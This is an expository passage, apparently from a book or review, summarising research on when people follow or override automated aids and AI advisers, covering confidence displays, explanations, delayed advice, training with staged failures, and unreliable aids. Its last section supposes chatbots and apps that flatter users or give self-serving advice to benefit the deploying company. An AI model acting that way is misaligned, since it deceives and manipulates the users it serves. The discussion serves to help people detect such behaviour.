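Behzad and colleagues suggest that the figures for similar people calibrate trust slightly better than confidence does. Their data do not settle this, since the differences in compliance were not significant and the confidence group scored a point higher. The figures came from a second program trained on the AI's mistakes, and only 66 percent of its predictions about whether the AI was right were correct. People also saw just a percentage. A plain statement that the AI does badly with, say, self-employed people might work differently, because people could apply it themselves.

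A confidence display can also fail by giving too little information. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment with the ship-steering aid, students who saw its confidence followed 61 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51 percent among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The displayed confidence ran only from 65 to 80 percent, so students had little reason to treat 68 percent very differently from 76 percent. Yet the aid's accuracy varied much more. On the hardest problems it showed 65 to 69 percent and was right 7 times out of 12, while on the easiest it showed 75 to 80 percent and was always right.

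A machine that is often wrong could still be useful if it were confident mainly when it was right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of this in which simulated AIs helped people judge which colour of dot was most common. Four of the AIs were right 66 percent of the time, and their confidence ranged from uninformative to almost perfectly informative. A fifth was right 55 percent of the time, about as often as an unaided person, but its confidence was almost perfectly informative. Someone who followed the fifth AI when it was confident and otherwise used their own judgement could be right about 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 80 percent of the time, assuming they were still right 55 percent of the time on the problems it got wrong. Someone who always followed the 66 percent AI with uninformative confidence would be right 66 percent of the time.

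Another approach is to use the machine's confidence to decide which cases people handle, without showing it to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers had an AI check facts and gave people the cases where its confidence was below a threshold. This was about 3 percent more accurate than using the AI alone. Showing the human fact-checkers everything the AI had produced, including its confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

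### Explanations

Explanations often make people comply more without helping them spot errors. In Patton and colleagues' experiment with the hostile ships, people who saw the aid's reasons, such as how many of the last 15 moves a ship had spent shadowing theirs, followed it on 74 percent of the trials where it was wrong. People who saw no reasons followed it on 68 percent of those trials, and the difference was not significant. People seemed to read the message, since they paused longer when it first appeared, but the aid worded its reasons the same way whether or not it had picked the right ship.

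*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result. Explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, anyone who complies more will score better on such a measure, even without Ben's skill.

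Other evidence is more favourable. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency, meaning information about what a machine is doing and why, greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation. It also made them rely more on the automation, which alone would improve their accuracy if the automation was more accurate than they were.

Telling people beforehand how a machine works may help more than giving a reason with each instruction. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, students learned in advance that the aid took account of the rule about passing behind other ships, which it had ignored in an earlier experiment. Students followed correct turn advice 72 percent of the time, up from 66 percent in the earlier experiment, and wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. The advance explanation may not account for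 these improvements, because the researchers had also changed the aid and were comparing separate groups of students. Even after the change, students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations rarely lead people to agree with an AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. People often lack a way to check the answer. The explanation "this route avoids traffic" doesn't help a driver check the route, but a recent photograph of the road would show her that it is a dirt track. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may check the evidence more.

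### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they complied. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of them also saw a note when its confidence was low. Others had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

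When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the three slower designs combined. On those questions, the slower designs raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still below the 49 percent for people without any AI. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

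Across all the questions, the slower designs made no difference to accuracy, which was 57 percent with them and 56 percent without. Judging by the published averages, the slower designs lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent on questions the AI got right. People became more cautious in general, and perhaps slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad. A rough calculation puts d′ at 0.2 with immediate suggestions and 0.5 with the slower designs, still far below Ben's 1.8.

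In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the slower designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Because these designs take more time, they suit a doctor choosing a drug better than a pilot with five seconds to respond.

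### Practice that includes failures

People could also learn a machine's weaknesses by seeing it fail in training, where mistakes do no harm. Ordinary practice may not include any failures. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time, a trainee who receives 50 instructions has a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it fail. Trainers therefore need to stage failures and tell trainees that they were staged. Otherwise, trainees will think the machine is worse than it is.

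There is little direct evidence that training can teach people to follow right instructions and refuse wrong ones. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people detect threats with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. With experience, people acted on more of the aid's alerts (compliance), relaxed more when it was silent (reliance) and scored higher. They had learned to use the aid more, but may not have learned to recognise its errors. Behzad and colleagues gave people ten practice trials, two of them with wrong advice, and told them after each trial whether they had been right. People who did better in practice later followed right advice more often, but everyone had the same practice, so they may just have been more skilled.

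What trainees learn from a failure probably matters more than how many failures they see. Someone who learns only that the machine sometimes fails will move their cut-off. To raise their d′, they have to learn to recognise the conditions in which it fails. A trainer can check whether d′ has risen by mixing right and wrong instructions in a later test and counting how many of each the trainee follows. The simulator practice that makes pilots more likely to obey collision-avoidance commands has a different aim, which is for pilots to comply nearly every time.

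### When an aid is worse than none

Some machines are too unreliable to be worth consulting. Wickens and Dixon put the limit at about 70 to 75 percent reliability. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

Newer work suggests that the limit depends on the person and the task. If someone follows a machine on a fixed share of occasions, w, without being able to tell when it is right, then:

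accuracy with the aid = (1 − w) × own accuracy + w × machine's accuracy

With a machine that is right 75 percent of the time and w = 0.4, someone who is right 85 percent of the time alone drops to 81 percent, while someone who is right 60 percent of the time alone rises to 66. On this simple view, an aid does harm when it is less accurate than the person using it. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was also right 75 percent of the time, at the edge of the range where aids are supposed to do harm, and it raised accuracy from 42 percent to 56 or 57. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid helped novices detect threats but made no detectable difference to certified screeners.

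A useless aid does not always make people less accurate. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right half the time, no better than chance. The aid slowed them down but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. It was probably easy to ignore because they could see the shapes and got feedback after every trial, whereas people in a smoky corridor have much less information to check an instruction against.

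*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds another condition, derived from a mathematical model in which people treat a machine's information as independent of their own even when the two overlap. A driver who has heard a traffic report may count it twice when her app uses the same report to tell her to change route. In the model, even a weak AI helps if the overlap is small, but if the overlap is large, a weak AI makes people perform worse and only a more capable one helps.

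People don't always use a reliable aid well. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, reports that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Other people's opinions can also reduce the benefit. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an AI that was right 85 percent of the time improved every worker's accuracy, but the gains were smaller when others could see how much workers relied on it. About one in four workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's own accuracy with its help no longer did so when their reliance was visible.

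### Judging whose goals a machine serves

Knowing whose goals a machine serves can also help people decide which instructions to check. A bank and its customer both want a lost card replaced quickly, so the customer can usually follow the bank's chatbot on that. They may want different things when she chooses an investment fund. If she distrusts the chatbot about everything, she will refuse more good advice along with the bad. If she instead checks its advice where the bank's interests differ from hers, she can refuse more of the bad advice and still follow the good.

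Schemmer and colleagues note that when an adviser's goals differ from the client's, its designers may want clients to accept more advice, not to tell good advice from bad. They expect this problem to shrink as more people who seek advice design their own AI advisers. But drivers, warehouse packers and bank customers mostly use systems that somebody else designed. If such a system's instructions are easy to check and refuse, that is some evidence of good intent, since a company that profits from bad advice has a reason to make checking hard.

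As with apologies, behaviour is evidence of intent only if well-meaning and self-serving machines behave differently. Friendliness is not evidence of good intent, because any company can program it, whatever the company wants. It can still influence people, as a humanoid shape seemed to in the virtual fire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which shared values fostered trust between people, and agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. A chatbot that flatters its user can therefore seem to be on her side and receive less scrutiny.

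Better evidence comes from cases where the company and the user want different things. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends the fund that is better for the customer in 90 percent of such cases if it is loyal to her, and in 20 percent if it serves the bank. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, one good recommendation that costs the bank money raises the probability that the chatbot is loyal to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. She would learn almost nothing from twenty good recommendations that also profit the bank, because both kinds of chatbot would make them. Even recommendations that cost the bank money can mislead her, since a bank may give up a few small sales to win trust before a large one.

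It also helps to know whom a machine's errors benefit. If a navigation app's bad detours were honest mistakes, as likely to cost the company money as to earn it some, the chance that at least nine out of ten would benefit the company is only about 1 percent. A single driver is unlikely to recognise ten bad detours, but a regulator or consumer group could collect thousands. Finding that most of them benefited the company would not prove that anybody planned it, because a company may fix the errors that cost it money before the ones that earn it money. But a driver would still have good reason to check the next detour that benefits the company.
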